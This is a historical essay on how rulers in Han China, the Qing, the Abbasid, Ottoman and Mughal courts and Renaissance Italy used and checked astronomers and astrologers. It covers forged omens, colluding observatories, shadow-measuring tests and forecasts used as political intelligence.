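
### How an eclipse became a complaint

After an eclipse in 178 BC, Emperor Wen issued an edict in which he blamed it on his own lack of virtue, asked his subjects to tell him his faults and called for men who would speak frankly. Pankenier (2012), in *On the Reliability of Han Dynasty Solar Eclipse Records*, matches the recorded eclipse to a real one that covered only about a fifth of the sun's diameter at the capital.

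Later emperors issued similar calls, and officials answered with *memorials*, written submissions to the throne. Morgan's *Remarks on the Source, Selection, Reliability, and Function of the Non-terrestrial Events* (2017) translates one that the palace official Shen Zhong sent to Emperor Ling in 179 or 180, after the emperor had invited sealed letters on any subject. Shen Zhong wrote that the eunuch Zhu Yu and his allies had plundered the provinces, and that the emperor was frightened, confused and surrounded by flatterers. He said that Heaven had sent locusts, invasions and an eclipse year after year to wake the emperor up. The emperor shelved the letter.

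The eclipses could not have shown that Zhu Yu was the problem. A supporter of the eunuchs could have used the same theory to blame a general or the emperor's wife. But the theory let Shen Zhong present his accusation against his sovereign as an explanation of Heaven's warning, which the emperor had asked to hear, rather than make it on his own authority.

Arguing from portents gave critics some protection. De Crespigny's *Portents of protest in the Later Han Dynasty* (1976) is about Xiang Kai, a scholar who came to the capital in 166 and told Emperor Huan that signs in the sky reflected the killing of honest officials and the power of the eunuchs. Court officials wanted him punished. The emperor decided that Xiang Kai's language was extreme but that he had argued from the regular patterns of the heavens, so he spared Xiang Kai's life and sentenced him to hard labour.

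After fires at shrines to the dynasty's founder, Dong Zhongshu drafted an essay on what the fires meant. A rival stole the draft and showed it to Emperor Wu, who passed it to a group of scholars. One of Dong's own students, not knowing who had written it, called it stupid. The court sentenced Dong to death. The emperor pardoned him, but he never again dared to discuss portents.

Emperors could also blame their ministers for portents. In the second century AD they often dismissed one of the three highest ministers after an eclipse or a flood. The first emperor of the Wei dynasty ended the practice in 221, when he told officials to stop impeaching those ministers over portents.

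### Which signs people made up

In the 1950s the sinologists Hans Bielenstein and Wolfram Eberhard argued that politics shaped the record of portents. Bielenstein compared the number of portents per year under different emperors and concluded that officials reported more of them under rulers they disliked. He thought officials almost never invented an eclipse but often deliberately left one out. Eberhard, who counted freak weather and monstrous births as well as signs in the sky, stressed that almost any Han official could report an omen and interpret it.

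There is some evidence that the official sources left out eclipses selectively. The historian Homer Dubs found that people could have seen 83 eclipses between 206 BC and AD 23, but the sources record only 55. For decades at a time they include every plainly visible eclipse, and at other times they omit whole groups. Several partial eclipses are missing from the records of the popular Emperor Wen's reign.

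But bad weather and carelessness could explain many of the gaps. Morgan finds nine visible eclipses missing from the main list for the Later Han, AD 25 to 220, and in five of them the moon hid no more than about 3 per cent of the sun. Observers in the capital missed seven others, which are in the list only because provincial officials saw them. Martin Kern, another sinologist, objects that Bielenstein counted only bad omens, although officials also reported good ones. Kern also points out that scholars sometimes decided only decades later that an event had been a bad omen, too late to admonish the emperor concerned.

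Pankenier checked all 127 recorded Han eclipses against modern calculations and found none that was provably a political fake. In *两汉《五行志》中的日食记录研究*, 李 (2015) checked 126 records from two official treatises and found that only 88 (70 per cent) describe an eclipse that people could have seen, and that 21 match no eclipse at all. The results differ partly because Pankenier accepts a wrongly dated record if correcting a plausible copying error makes it match a real eclipse. This is reasonable when one character is wrong, but less convincing when he has to change the year, month and day together. He concedes that seven of the earlier records need further support.

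Still, inventing an eclipse would have been foolish, because anyone in the capital could check the sky, officials hundreds of miles away sent their own reports, and deceiving the emperor was a capital crime. Pankenier follows de Crespigny in concluding that officials distorted the meaning of the signs but did not falsify the sightings. Interpreters also had the benefit of hindsight. Of the 72 eclipses in the Later Han list, 43 come with an explanation, and Morgan notes that most of these refer to events that happened after the eclipse. The eclipse of AD 26, for example, supposedly warned of a rebel whom the emperor defeated three years later.

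Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes slows down, stops and moves backwards for a while. When it lingered near Antares, the red star in the constellation the Chinese called the Heart, astrologers expected the emperor to die or his chancellor to fall. Huang Yi-long, a Taiwanese historian of science, calculated where Mars had been on each recorded occasion. Morgan reports that 17 of the 23 records in the official histories are false, and that most of the roughly forty real occurrences went unrecorded. The World of Chinese (2020) cites a later count by Liu and Wu, in which more than half of 25 records are wrong, and adds that scholars still dispute whether the false records had political motives.

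Ordinary carelessness cannot explain an error rate of 74 per cent. Ma and Liu, in *Celestial Events Recorded in Memoir of Ming Dynasty*, found that only 4.1 per cent of that dynasty's records of the moon and planets passing close to other bodies were wrong. That is the lowest rate of any dynasty, but it is still far below 74 per cent. Historians probably added some of the false sightings long afterwards, and Huang thinks they did so because they liked one emperor's death to echo another's. A sign added later cannot have misled a ruler, so the count does not show how many rulers acted on false reports, though at least one probably did.

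### The chancellor who died for Mars

The World of Chinese retells an old fable about Lord Jing of Song, who faced this omen in 480 BC. His astrologer offered to transfer the bad luck to his chancellor, his people or the harvest. Lord Jing refused all three, and Mars moved away that night.

Early in 7 BC Emperor Cheng received a report that Mars was standing by the constellation called the Heart. An official who knew the stars said that a great minister should take the misfortune on himself. The emperor sent his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, a letter blaming him for floods, banditry and the poverty of the people, and Zhai killed himself the same day. The emperor kept the reason secret and gave Zhai a lavish funeral, like the one the Assyrian court gave the substitute king Damqî. Emperor Cheng died about five weeks after Zhai.

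Chang and Huang (1990), in *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China*, calculate that Mars was between the constellations Corvus and Virgo at the time, far from Antares, and conclude that someone invented the report for a political purpose. Any trained astronomer could have seen that it was false, but Chang and Huang suggest that people may not have questioned it because they believed Heaven could move a planet away from its predicted place. If so, even a correct calculation could not have proved the forger wrong.

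No one knows who forged the report. Wang Mang, the most powerful man at court, was a nephew of the emperor's mother, and Zhai's son later died leading a revolt against him. That is not evidence that Wang Mang invented the sighting, but he soon used signs for his own political ends.

Ban Gu, the main historian of the Former Han, describes how Wang Mang ruled through two child emperors while the signs in his favour became more explicit. First, envoys from the far south brought a white pheasant, a gift that legend associated with an earlier regent, the saintly Duke of Zhou. Ban Gu says Wang Mang had arranged the gift. In AD 6 someone dug up a white stone with red writing on it telling him to become emperor. His aunt, the dowager empress, called the stone a fraud but could not stop him from becoming "acting" emperor.

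In AD 8 a student named Ai Zhang left a bronze casket at the temple of the dynasty's founder. The documents inside named Wang Mang emperor and listed eleven men who should be his ministers. Ai Zhang had included himself and two invented men, Wang Xing and Wang Sheng, whose names he chose because they sounded lucky. Wang Mang took the throne, searched for men with those names and gave high office to two of them, a former gate clerk and a cake seller.

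Ban Gu served the restored Han dynasty, so he had reason to make Wang Mang look ridiculous. But the appointments would have been sensible for someone who needed people to believe the casket. If Wang Mang had ignored two of its names, he would have admitted that he was free to ignore the rest. He also could not control what others forged, and people began producing omens to win titles. In AD 10 Zhen Xun, the son of one of his closest allies, produced one to show that he should marry Wang Mang's widowed daughter. Wang Mang had him hunted down and killed.

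### The bureau and its rivals

The Grand Clerk ran the Han observatory. According to the job description Morgan quotes, he prepared the calendar, chose lucky days for state sacrifices, funerals and weddings, and recorded portents. Later dynasties kept a similar office under various names until 1912.

Astronomers could find mistakes in their calendar by checking it against eclipses, a kind of test that Zhai's accusers did not face. A solar eclipse can happen only at new moon, so a calendar that puts one on any other day is wrong. In AD 92 an official named Jia Kui tested two methods of calculation on old eclipse records. For 23 eclipses between AD 25 and 89, the method adopted in 104 BC put only five at new moon, and the method of AD 85 put 17 there. For 23 eclipses before 104 BC, the older method put 17 at new moon and the newer one seven. Each method fitted its own period, but its errors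 grew over time, which nobody could have discovered without the old records.

Morgan thinks the office was meant to be a professional, loyal check on officials and prophets who kept announcing the end of the dynasty. The work could be dangerous. Morgan translates a story from a lost biography in which a palace attendant complained in 158 that the Grand Clerk, Chen Yuan, had made light of an eclipse that meant the end of the Han. Chen Yuan told the truth under questioning, which angered Liang Ji, the general who dominated the court and wanted the matter kept quiet. Liang Ji had him jailed for losing some instruments. In 1524 the Ming emperor banished an astronomer, Le Huo, for honestly reporting that a gathering of five planets was unlucky. Pankenier says flattering interpretations usually came from people outside the bureau.

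Emperors also restricted what others could know about the heavens. Under Emperor Ming of the Southern Qi, who ruled from 494 to 498, the court kept all reports of celestial events secret, so the dynasty's historian had to end his astronomical treatise in 494. The Tang law code of 653 set a penalty of two years' penal servitude for anyone who privately owned astronomical instruments, star charts or books of prophecy, or who studied the omens of the sky. In 977 the Song emperor Taizong had local officials send him people who practised astrology. Of the 351 they sent, he kept 68 for his astronomical bureau and had the others tattooed on the face and banished.

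Like the Roman bans on private forecasts, these laws kept rebels from learning or inventing a date for the dynasty's fall. They also left hardly anyone outside the government who could tell the emperor that his astronomers were wrong. The Song court therefore built a second observatory inside the palace, with its own water clock and bronze instruments. Each night the palace observatory had to deliver its report before the gates opened and the bureau's report came in, so that officials could compare the two. The Assyrian king Sennacherib is said to have separated his diviners for the same reason.

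Shen Kuo, a statesman and scientist who ran the bureau in the 1070s, says in his *Dream Pool Essays* that the two offices secretly agreed on what to write and submitted matching reports. They copied the positions of the planets from a table without looking at the sky. This had gone on for years, and everyone knew. Shen Kuo exposed the fraud and had six men dismissed, but he adds that the old habits soon returned.

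Unlike Sennacherib, who had reason to worry if his diviners disagreed, Song officials should have been suspicious that their observatories' reports always matched. Suppose two honest offices each independently miss something on one night in ten. On 18 nights in a hundred, one will report something the other missed, so the chance that they agree every night for a month is 0.82³⁰, or about one in 400. But the staff had nothing to gain from an honest disagreement, since it meant that at least one office had made a mistake.

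The table the astronomers copied from also could not replace observation. A table can predict where Jupiter will be, but not that a comet will appear, and the court paid for two observatories mainly to hear about events like comets.

### Adam Schall, Yang Guangxian and the shadows

After the Manchus of the Qing dynasty took Beijing in 1644, Adam Schall, a Jesuit missionary from Cologne, predicted a solar eclipse for them more accurately than the Chinese and Muslim astronomers. The Manchus put him in charge of the astronomical bureau.

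Yang Guangxian, a scholar who hated Christianity, brought charges against Schall in 1664. He said that Schall's calendar was wrong, that the Jesuits were plotting rebellion, and that the bureau had picked an unlucky time for the funeral of an infant prince in 1658. The prince's mother and then the emperor had died within three years, and Yang blamed the funeral for their deaths. Regents were ruling for the new emperor, Kangxi, who was a child. Schall was in his seventies and had lost his speech after a stroke, so his younger colleague, the Flemish Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest, spoke for him.

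According to the Jesuits, their forecast of an eclipse in January 1665, during the trial, was again the most accurate. The court still sentenced Schall to death by slicing. In April an earthquake struck Beijing, and the regents, who took it as a warning from Heaven, declared an amnesty. Schall was released and died the next year, but the court beheaded five Chinese Christians who had worked for him at the bureau.

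Yang became head of the bureau, although he protested that he understood the principles of the calendar but not the calculations. He had written that it was better for China to have no good calendar than to have Westerners there. He relied on Wu Mingxuan, a Muslim astronomer who had his own grievance against Schall.

Late in 1668 Kangxi, now 14, asked whether there was some visible way to settle the matter. Verbiest proposed that each side predict the length of an upright pole's shadow at noon. In late December the noon sun at Beijing stands about 27 degrees above the horizon, so the shadow is almost twice as long as the pole is tall. With an eight-foot pole, an astronomer who put the sun one degree too low would predict a shadow about eight inches too long, an error that a courtier who knew no astronomy could see.

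On each of three days that December, officials watched the shadow reach Verbiest's mark. Yang and Wu could not match him. In February, Verbiest correctly predicted the positions of the sun, the moon and two planets. Kangxi dismissed Yang and gave Verbiest charge of the calendar.

The tests showed that Verbiest could calculate where the sun and planets would be and that his rivals could not. They did not show that European astronomy was better than Chinese astronomy at its best. Chinese astronomers had measured noon shadows for many centuries, and in the 13th century Guo Shoujing used a pole about forty feet high. Verbiest taught Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the Earth, but the shadow could not confirm this, because it would have been the same length if the Earth circled the sun.

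Measuring shadows could not show whether the Jesuits were disloyal or whether the hour of a funeral could kill an emperor. The court cleared Schall's name only after Kangxi had the chief regent, Oboi, arrested in June 1669. The same evidence had been available in 1665, but Kangxi had more reason than the regents to act on it, since overturning their verdict weakened them. He still did not allow the Jesuits to convert his subjects.

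Verbiest wrote tracts that year against choosing lucky days, but the bureau went on choosing them after he took over.

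## Court astrologers under the Abbasids, Ottomans and Mughals

Astrologers at Muslim courts also worked mainly on choosing lucky days, the practice Verbiest could not stop in Beijing. Their best-known choice was 30 July 762, when the caliph al-Mansur laid the foundations of Baghdad, twelve years after his dynasty, the Abbasids, had overthrown the Umayyads. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Abū Sahl Nawbaḵt* names two of the astrologers who picked the moment: Nawbakht, an Iranian who had converted from Zoroastrianism to Islam under al-Mansur's influence, and Masha'allah.

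The scholar al-Biruni, writing around the year 1000, recorded the chart. It shows Jupiter, a planet of good fortune, in Sagittarius, a sign it rules, as that sign rises in the east. Jupiter takes about a year to cross a sign, and Sagittarius rises for roughly two hours every day, so al-Mansur could have met both conditions on almost any day for months. The other planets narrowed the choice, but the main requirement would hardly have delayed construction. Within three months a rebel named Ibrahim began a revolt that lasted into January 763, and Nawbakht advised al-Mansur on that too.

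### Conjunctions and the fall of dynasties

Astrologers also offered the caliphs a theory of history based on the conjunctions, or meetings, of Jupiter and Saturn. Jupiter goes round the zodiac in about 12 years and Saturn in about 29½, so they meet roughly every 20 years. Each conjunction happens about 243 degrees (eight signs and a few degrees) further round than the last, so after three steps the planets meet almost where they started. Successive conjunctions therefore fall in the same group of three signs for about 240 years, until the extra degrees carry them into the next group. There are four groups, so the whole cycle takes about 960 years. In the usual version of the theory, the 20-year conjunctions brought new rulers, the shifts between groups brought new dynasties, and the longest cycle brought new prophets and religions.

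A set of 21 horoscopes, probably calculated by the astronomer al-Battani, applies these ideas to early Islam. One conjunction fell in 571, the year the set gives for Muhammad's birth, and another in 630, two years before his death. His migration to Medina in 622, from which Muslims count their years, fell between conjunctions, so for that year the set instead uses a chart cast for the anniversary of his birth. An astrologer with several kinds of chart could usually find one that fitted. Even conjunctions alone could be matched to many events, since half of all events fall within five years of one.

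Borrut (2026) argues in *Astrology and History in Early Islam* that astrologers had a large and neglected part in creating Islamic historical writing. The most ambitious of them was Abu Ma'shar, who worked in ninth-century Baghdad. His *Book of Thousands* survives only in fragments and summaries. *Kitāb al-Ulūf (Book of Thousands)* describes it as a world chronology meant to tie past, present and future events to the cycles of the planets.

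The theory suited a new dynasty. A conjunction had fallen in about 749, as the Abbasids were seizing power, so an astrologer could present their victory as fated. But the next was due in about 769, during al-Mansur's reign, and another would follow every twenty years. Anyone who accepted that the planets had brought down the Umayyads had to accept that they would one day bring down the Abbasids, and could try to work out when. The Mandate of Heaven had the same drawback for Chinese emperors, though it made a dynasty's end depend on how its emperors governed.

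### The Ottoman chief astrologer

The Ottoman sultans left much fuller records than the caliphs. The historian A. Tunç Şen follows their court astrologers, or *munajjims*, from 1450 to 1600 in *Forgotten Experts* (2025). Earlier sultans had hired astrologers as needed. Under Bayezid II (reigned 1481–1512), they became a permanent unit of one to six astrologers under a chief, and the office lasted until the empire's end in the twentieth century.

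Bayezid was enthusiastic about astrology. His childhood friend Müeyyedzade, who became one of his leading scholars and administrators, owned about 7,000 books, and Şen estimates that at least 15 per cent of them were about the heavens. In an interview for The Astrology Podcast's *Ottoman Court Astrology* (2025), Şen describes the court as a "school without walls". The religious colleges did not teach astrology systematically, so pupils learned it from their fathers or from other masters. The palace treasury also held astrolabes and other instruments that few practitioners could afford.

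The chief astrologer's main duty was to prepare an almanac, which he presented to the sultan by the spring equinox. It gave medical advice and had a section for each of the seven planets known at the time. Each planet stood for a part of society: Mars for soldiers, Jupiter for religious scholars, Venus for musicians and women. Eclipses came last because they were unlucky. In Assyria an eclipse had sent King Esarhaddon into hiding for a hundred days, but Ottoman astrologers usually assigned the bad luck to the empire's main enemy. If the sultan was fighting the Safavids of Iran, they predicted the Safavids' fall.

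Astrologers also sent the palace notes, usually a page long, naming the best moment to begin something. Hundreds survive, covering campaigns, weddings, appointments and mosques. Aydüz's *The institution of Chief Astrologer in the Ottoman State* lists accessions and declarations of war among the events they timed. But the only accession charts Şen has found were drawn up after the ceremony. He suggests that astrologers avoided making them earlier because they might lose their posts under a new sultan. Astrologers could use a later chart to tell a sultan that he had chosen his moment well, but not to influence the choice.

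Ottoman court astrologers could argue over a few minutes. When they were choosing the moment to found Süleyman's mosque in Istanbul, the Süleymaniye, the astrologer and poet Riyazi wrote about 25 pages to prove his colleagues wrong. All of them, Riyazi included, wanted Leo rising, with the moon and Venus together in Taurus. But his colleagues wanted the 20th degree of Leo on the horizon and he wanted the 22nd, a difference of around ten minutes. Riyazi claims that they gave way, but his is the only account, and he was a badly paid subordinate who thought he should have been chief.

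Süleyman, who reigned from 1520 to 1566, loved esoteric knowledge but cut the astrologers' pay. He preferred *lettrism*, the search for hidden meanings in letters, and a practitioner named Haydar, who told him what he wanted to hear, that he would be the last ruler on earth. Pfeffer writes in a History Today review of *Forgotten Experts* that astrologers rarely claimed certainty and kept to identifying lucky and unlucky moments, while lettrists predicted particular deaths and defeats and recommended policies, such as capturing Bahrain. Haydar also wrote that astrologers knew nothing useful. The astrologers' caution was more defensible, but it lost them influence to rivals who sounded more certain.

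### The observatory in Istanbul

Astrologers calculated planetary positions from tables, some more than a century old. When a predicted eclipse failed to appear, they blamed the tables, and some asked for an observatory to make better ones. Süleyman's court never funded the one Riyazi requested. Taqi al-Din, a scholar from Damascus, became chief astrologer in 1571. According to Muslim Heritage's *Taqi al-Din Ibn Ma’ruf*, he told Sultan Murad III that the standard tables, compiled for the Central Asian ruler Ulugh Beg, contained errors that new observations could correct. Murad paid for the whole observatory. Taqi al-Din was observing from the partly finished building in 1577, and the state demolished it on 22 January 1580.

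One explanation for the demolition of Taqi al-Din's observatory is that he made a bad forecast. In the usual story, he told Murad that the bright comet of 1577 promised victory over Persia, and then plague and a run of deaths at court discredited him. The encyclopedia article *Taqi al Din* lists both wrong forecasts and politics as causes. But the Persian war opened with Ottoman victories, so the forecast had not plainly failed. Murad could also have dismissed him and kept the observatory.

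A second explanation for the demolition is clerical hostility. Muslim Heritage's *Development of Astronomy in Ottomans* reports that the empire's chief jurist issued a decree alleging that disasters struck countries with observatories. An American Institute of Physics caption in *Astronomers in Instanbul* attributes the demolition to suspicion of "impious astrological investigations", but the jurist's reported argument was about danger to the state, not impiety. D'hulster (2026), reviewing Şen's book, notes that the jurist who approved the demolition was a pupil of Ebussuud, who had laid the foundation stone of the Süleymaniye at a time calculated by an astrologer. Ekinci, in *Legends About Taqi al-Din and the Demolished Ottoman Observatory*, also rejects the popular tale of clerics destroying science.

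The history of earlier observatories may have misleadingly seemed to support the jurist. Şen notes that they usually closed when the ruler who paid for them died, because his successor saw no reason to go on paying. Someone looking back at these closures might conclude that the observatories had caused the rulers' deaths.

The third explanation is rivalry at court. In D'hulster's summary, the opposition came largely from mystics of the Halveti order, who offered their own guidance about the future and competed with astrologers for influence over the sultan. Şen adds a possible feud between the chief jurist and Taqi al-Din. He also wonders how ordinary people saw instruments that he says stood 15 or 20 metres high. Some contemporaries thought they were magical objects, and officials had earlier refused to let Riyazi put up human-sized talismans against plague because they feared alarming the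 public.

Rivalry explains the most, since it accounts for why the sultan eagerly funded the observatory and then destroyed it. But Şen calls the details hazy, and the rivals could have cited the frightening instruments as a reason to destroy it. Hostility to astrology is the least likely cause, because the sultans went on receiving astrological almanacs for more than three centuries.

### Horoscopes for Mughal emperors

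The Mughals, who ruled much of India from 1526, descended from the Central Asian conqueror Timur, whose titles included Lord of the Conjunction. The historian Richard Eaton, in Five Books' *Books by A. Azfar Moin*, explains that people expected anyone born under a conjunction of Jupiter and Saturn to restore order or even be a messiah. Shah Jahan, the fifth Mughal emperor, took the same title. He was born in 1592, between the conjunctions of 1583 and 1603, so his astrologers must have counted a different planetary conjunction or ignored the date.

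The second Mughal emperor, Humayun, organised his court around the planets, which determined the colour of his clothes and the business he did on each day of the week. In 1532 he introduced a special headdress, the Crown of Glory, for himself and his courtiers. In *The Millennial Sovereign* (2012), the historian A. Azfar Moin treats this as the beginning of a Mughal imperial cult. The Book Review's *Mystical Sovereignty In Islam* summarises his wider argument that Muslim kingship in this period combined monarchy with sainthood and drew legitimacy from astrology and alchemy. Because Humayun was an expert in astrology himself, as Tiberius had been, his advisers had little opening to use it to contradict him. His astrology did not prevent him from losing his kingdom in 1540, and he spent fifteen years recovering it.

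Humayun was a fugitive when his son Akbar was born in 1542. Decades later, when Akbar ruled most of northern India, his minister Abu'l-Fazl wrote the *Akbarnama*, the official history of the reign, and included four horoscopes by four astrologers. The horoscopes differ on which sign was rising at Akbar's birth, the starting point for reading a chart. Mawlana Chand, who served Humayun's household, gave Virgo. Fathullah Shirazi, a famous scholar who joined the court in the 1580s, gave Leo, the traditional sign of kings and the sign ruled by the sun. By then Akbar was venerating the sun in public.

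Part of the disagreement among the four was technical. Indian astrologers started the zodiac at a different point from Greek and Persian ones, and by the sixteenth century the gap was more than half a sign, so the two systems could give different signs for the same moment. Astrologers also had some choice. A new sign rises about every two hours, so an astrologer who suspects that the recorded time of birth is an hour out in either direction will nearly always have two signs to pick from. When Fathullah made his choice, everyone already knew what kind of king the baby had become. Khazeni, a practising astrologer, collected more than 25 manuscripts of the work and reports in *Horoscope of Akbar the Great* that many copyists left the charts blank and others got them wrong, so perhaps few readers checked them.

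Akbar also used the calendar. The first Islamic millennium ended in 1591–92. Because Muslim years are lunar, it lasted about 970 solar years, close to the 960 of the great conjunction cycle. Moin (2012), in *Final Report on American Institute of Pakistan Studies Grant*, points out that people widely expected religions and dynasties to undergo upheaval at this point, and that Akbar timed his religious circle, the *Din-i ilahi* or Divine Religion, to coincide with it. A forecast of upheaval is dangerous to a king whose subjects expect it to bring him down, so Akbar presented himself as the upheaval's result.

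### The case against the astrologers

Astrologers worked under constant religious attack. Critics often repeated a saying ascribed to Muhammad that all astrologers are liars. In another, he says that no eclipse of the sun or moon marks anyone's death or life, which contradicts the belief behind the Assyrian substitute kings. Jurists objected mainly that astrology gave the stars power that belonged to God. Philosophers, including Ibn Sina (Avicenna), also objected.

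The fullest political critique came from the North African historian and statesman Ibn Khaldun in the late fourteenth century. In *A Refutation of Astrology, the Weakness of Its Achievements*, a chapter of his introduction to history, he begins by asking how astrologers could know what they claim. He argues that learning from experience requires repetition, and that some movements of the heavens take so long to repeat that all human lives together would be too short to observe them. This is a serious problem for the conjunction theory, because when he wrote, its 960-year cycle had not yet repeated since the conjunction of 571.

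Ibn Khaldun then disputes the method of Ptolemy, the Greek authority whom the astrologers followed. Ptolemy had inferred each planet's nature from whether it strengthened or weakened the sun's influence when the two were together. Ibn Khaldun replies that the sun is so much stronger than the planets that nobody could notice the difference. He adds that even perfect knowledge of the planets would not be enough, because they are only one cause among many. A child, for example, also inherits the nature of its father and its species. The astrologer has to guess at the other causes, and his guesses have no effect on what happens.

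Ibn Khaldun's last argument is that astrology endangers the state. Astrologers lead people to expect a crisis in a dynasty, which encourages its enemies to attack. He says he had seen much of this himself. He adds that an occasional correct forecast persuades ignorant people that all the others must be true. He concludes that rulers should forbid astrology. Augustus had reached a similar conclusion about forecasts of his own death, although, unlike Ibn Khaldun, he believed in astrology.

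Ptolemy had already conceded that astrology was conjecture and that the stars were natural causes, subordinate to the divine decree. D'hulster reports that Ottoman astrologers defended themselves in the same way, describing their judgments as probable and the heavens as subject to God's will. Critics could call this convenient, but Şen thinks the astrologers may have believed it. The defence answers the charge of impiety well enough but is weaker against Ibn Khaldun's charge of ignorance, since calling a forecast probable requires some idea of how often such forecasts come true, and nobody seems to have kept count.

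Müeyyedzade was more aggressive. He wrote that a famous philosopher who had attacked astrology did not understand the subject. He addressed, among other points, the old objection that twins, born under nearly the same sky, lead different lives. An astrologer can answer that a few minutes matter, as they did to Riyazi. But that answer requires clocks and tables accurate to a few minutes, and the Ottoman astrologers complained that their tables could miss an eclipse altogether. A better observatory would have corrected the eclipse predictions, but it could not have shown whether an eclipse harmed the Safavids.

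### When the advice changed a decision

Ottoman History Podcast's *Astrologers and Authority in the Ottoman Empire* (2026) says that the munajjims usually advised on when to act, not whether. In one case from around 1700, the chief astrologer and his deputy disagreed about when a campaign should begin. Officials asked the sultan to decide, and he told them to follow whoever had the greater expertise, which suggests that he wanted a lucky hour but did not much mind which. According to TheCollector's *How and When Did Astrology Influence the Ottoman Empire?*, Selim III, who came to the throne in 1789, did not believe in astrology but kept the court astrologers because it was customary.

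Even when astrologers advised only on timing, it is hard to show that anyone followed their advice. The notes record the hour the astrologer recommended but rarely the hour the work began. According to chronicles, Mehmed II followed his astrologers when he attacked Constantinople in 1453, but their report has not survived. Stories of astrologers being punished for mistakes are no more reliable. One chronicler implies that an astrologer named Ozri died after wrongly forecasting the siege of Rhodes in 1522, but Şen found that he lived long after the siege.

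The best evidence of real influence is an earlier plan against Rhodes. In 1519 Selim I, Bayezid's son, asked his astrologers when to attack the island. They told him to wait because the first three months looked bad, and he did. Selim had already conquered Syria and Egypt and did not need an excuse for caution. But the fleet may have had other reasons to stay in port, and the astrologers' advice would have been a respectable way to explain the delay. Selim died the next year without attacking, and Rhodes was later taken by Süleyman, who cut the astrologers' pay.

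## Astrologers and occult advisers at European courts, 1450–1700

In the 1490s, foreign ambassadors in Milan reported home on the movements of Ludovico Sforza, who ruled the duchy for his young nephew Gian Galeazzo and became duke himself in 1494. They often recorded the hour when he actually acted, which is missing from the Ottoman notes, and noted when he was following his astrologer's timetable.

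### What Ludovico Sforza asked

The astrologer, Ambrogio Varesi da Rosate, was also Ludovico's doctor. Besides choosing lucky hours, he answered *interrogations* by casting a chart for the moment when the client asked a question. This method didn't require anyone's time of birth, which made it useful for questions about foreign rulers.

On 20 July 1492 Ludovico wrote to ask Varesi whether Pope Innocent VIII, who was ill and unfriendly to Milan, would die (Azzolini 2005, *Reading Health in the Stars*). Varesi replied that Innocent would probably die on 3 August or on the 10th or 11th, and that the next pope would favour Ludovico's family. Innocent died on 25 July, but Ludovico did not question the method and relied on the assurance about the next pope. The forecast was a weak test, since anyone with an informant at the sickbed might have guessed that the pope had only weeks to live.

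A week later Varesi studied the chart for the moment of Innocent's death and warned that greed or disloyalty could spoil the family's plans. Ludovico told his brother Ascanio, a cardinal, to be generous to the other cardinals and careful in choosing allies. Ascanio then helped elect Rodrigo Borgia as Alexander VI. Any experienced politician could have given the same advice before a papal election. The chart may still have mattered, because it made Ludovico cautious about a result he had been counting on.

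Most of Varesi's work concerned timing. *Ludovico il Moro e l'astrologia*, a study in Italian that draws on the ambassadors' letters, gives many examples. The day after Gian Galeazzo died in October 1494, Ludovico waited until the seventeenth hour after sunset, about ten in the morning, before riding out dressed in gold for the crowd to acclaim him duke. He had an astrologer choose the moment for first writing his full title. When the emperor's formal grant of the duchy arrived, he held the ceremony privately in his chamber on a Friday because the hour was good. According to Cooley's review of Azzolini's *The Duke and the Stars*, he also timed his wedding and its consummation by the stars.

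These delays did Ludovico little harm, because he had already decided to take the duchy and Varesi chose only the hour. But Varesi was worth cultivating because he saw the duke's plans in advance. In 1491 the ambassador of Ferrara advised his own duke to send him a length of crimson velvet, since a present to him was never wasted. The Venetian diarist Marin Sanudo reported that Ludovico never departed from his astrologer's advice. Ludovico's rivals might also have been able to predict his movements, because astrologers across Italy learned the same rules from much the same books, including those of Abu Ma'shar, the theorist of conjunctions.

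### Forecasts as intelligence

Ludovico's elder brother Galeazzo Maria, duke until 1476, was a more careful client. Omodeo (2013), in *Uses and Abuses of Astrology in Renaissance Milan*, notes that he put the same question to several astrologers without telling them he had asked the others. This protected him against a bribed astrologer better than Ludovico's reliance on Varesi did. But agreement among the astrologers, like agreement among the Assyrian liver-readers, would not have shown that their rules worked.

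In 1475 Galeazzo asked the astrologer Annius of Viterbo whether his enemy King Ferrante of Naples would soon die. Ferrante lived until 1494. Forecasts of Galeazzo's own death were circulating in northern Italy before three men murdered him in church on 26 December 1476. Cooley writes that the killers exploited the forecasts. Azzolini (2010), in *The political uses of astrology*, treats such predictions as signs of political tensions that people did not otherwise express openly. Both can be true, because people are more likely to forecast a duke's death when many of them want it, and a forecast may then persuade a plotter that others will support him.

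Galeazzo understood the danger of predictions about rulers, and in 1474 he wrote to his ambassador in Ferrara that the pope should excommunicate astrologers who named particular princes. He also reportedly starved a priest to death for foretelling that his reign would be short. Yet he saw nothing wrong with asking astrologers about Ferrante. Gagné (2013), in *The Duke and the Stars*, another review of Azzolini's book, points out that the Sforza could take a forecast seriously without believing it, because it was news as long as other people believed it.

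Azzolini compares Renaissance astrologers with modern economists, describing both as trained professionals who offer conjectures rather than certainty. The comparison helps explain why an intelligent duke would consult an astrologer. It is too generous to astrologers in one respect, because economists' forecasts are on public record and critics can score them.

Ludovico finally sought a wider range of opinions in August 1499, when a French army was overrunning his duchy. A council of astrologers met in Milan on the 22nd. They agreed that the stars were unfavourable but thought he might still win. They disagreed about whether the danger would end on 27 September or last until the new year. Varesi, who had predicted a calm September from his own charts, argued against the majority before giving way. Ludovico fled early in September. *Ludovico il Moro e l'astrologia* argues that the forecasts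 helped persuade him that resistance was useless. But he also had no sign of the help Emperor Maximilian owed him, some of his castle commanders had betrayed him, and the Venetians had invaded from the other side.

The French captured Varesi, and Gian Galeazzo's widow, Isabella, said he had confessed to poisoning her husband on Ludovico's orders. The evidence is third-hand, since an ambassador heard it from a nobleman who had heard it from Isabella, whom Ludovico had once accused of attempted poisoning. Ludovico replaced Varesi with a rival named Ermodoro. When Ludovico briefly recovered Milan in 1500, he entered at daybreak on his astrologer's advice, according to a letter cited by Gagné, and by April the French had taken him prisoner.

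### Catherine de' Medici and Elizabeth I

Legend has done more to shape the reputation of the advisers around Catherine de' Medici, who dominated French politics for much of the period from 1560 to her death in 1589. Nostradamus, a doctor and almanac writer from Provence, supposedly foretold that her husband, Henry II, would die in a tournament, as he did in 1559. The verse usually quoted as the prediction describes a young lion who defeats an old one and puts out his eyes in a golden cage. It gives no name or date, and the earliest known printed claim that it referred to Henry came decades after the king's death. According to The Conversation's *The dangerous business of predicting the death of popes* (2025), Nostradamus wrote obscurely on purpose, because a plain forecast about a ruler could have ended his career or his life.

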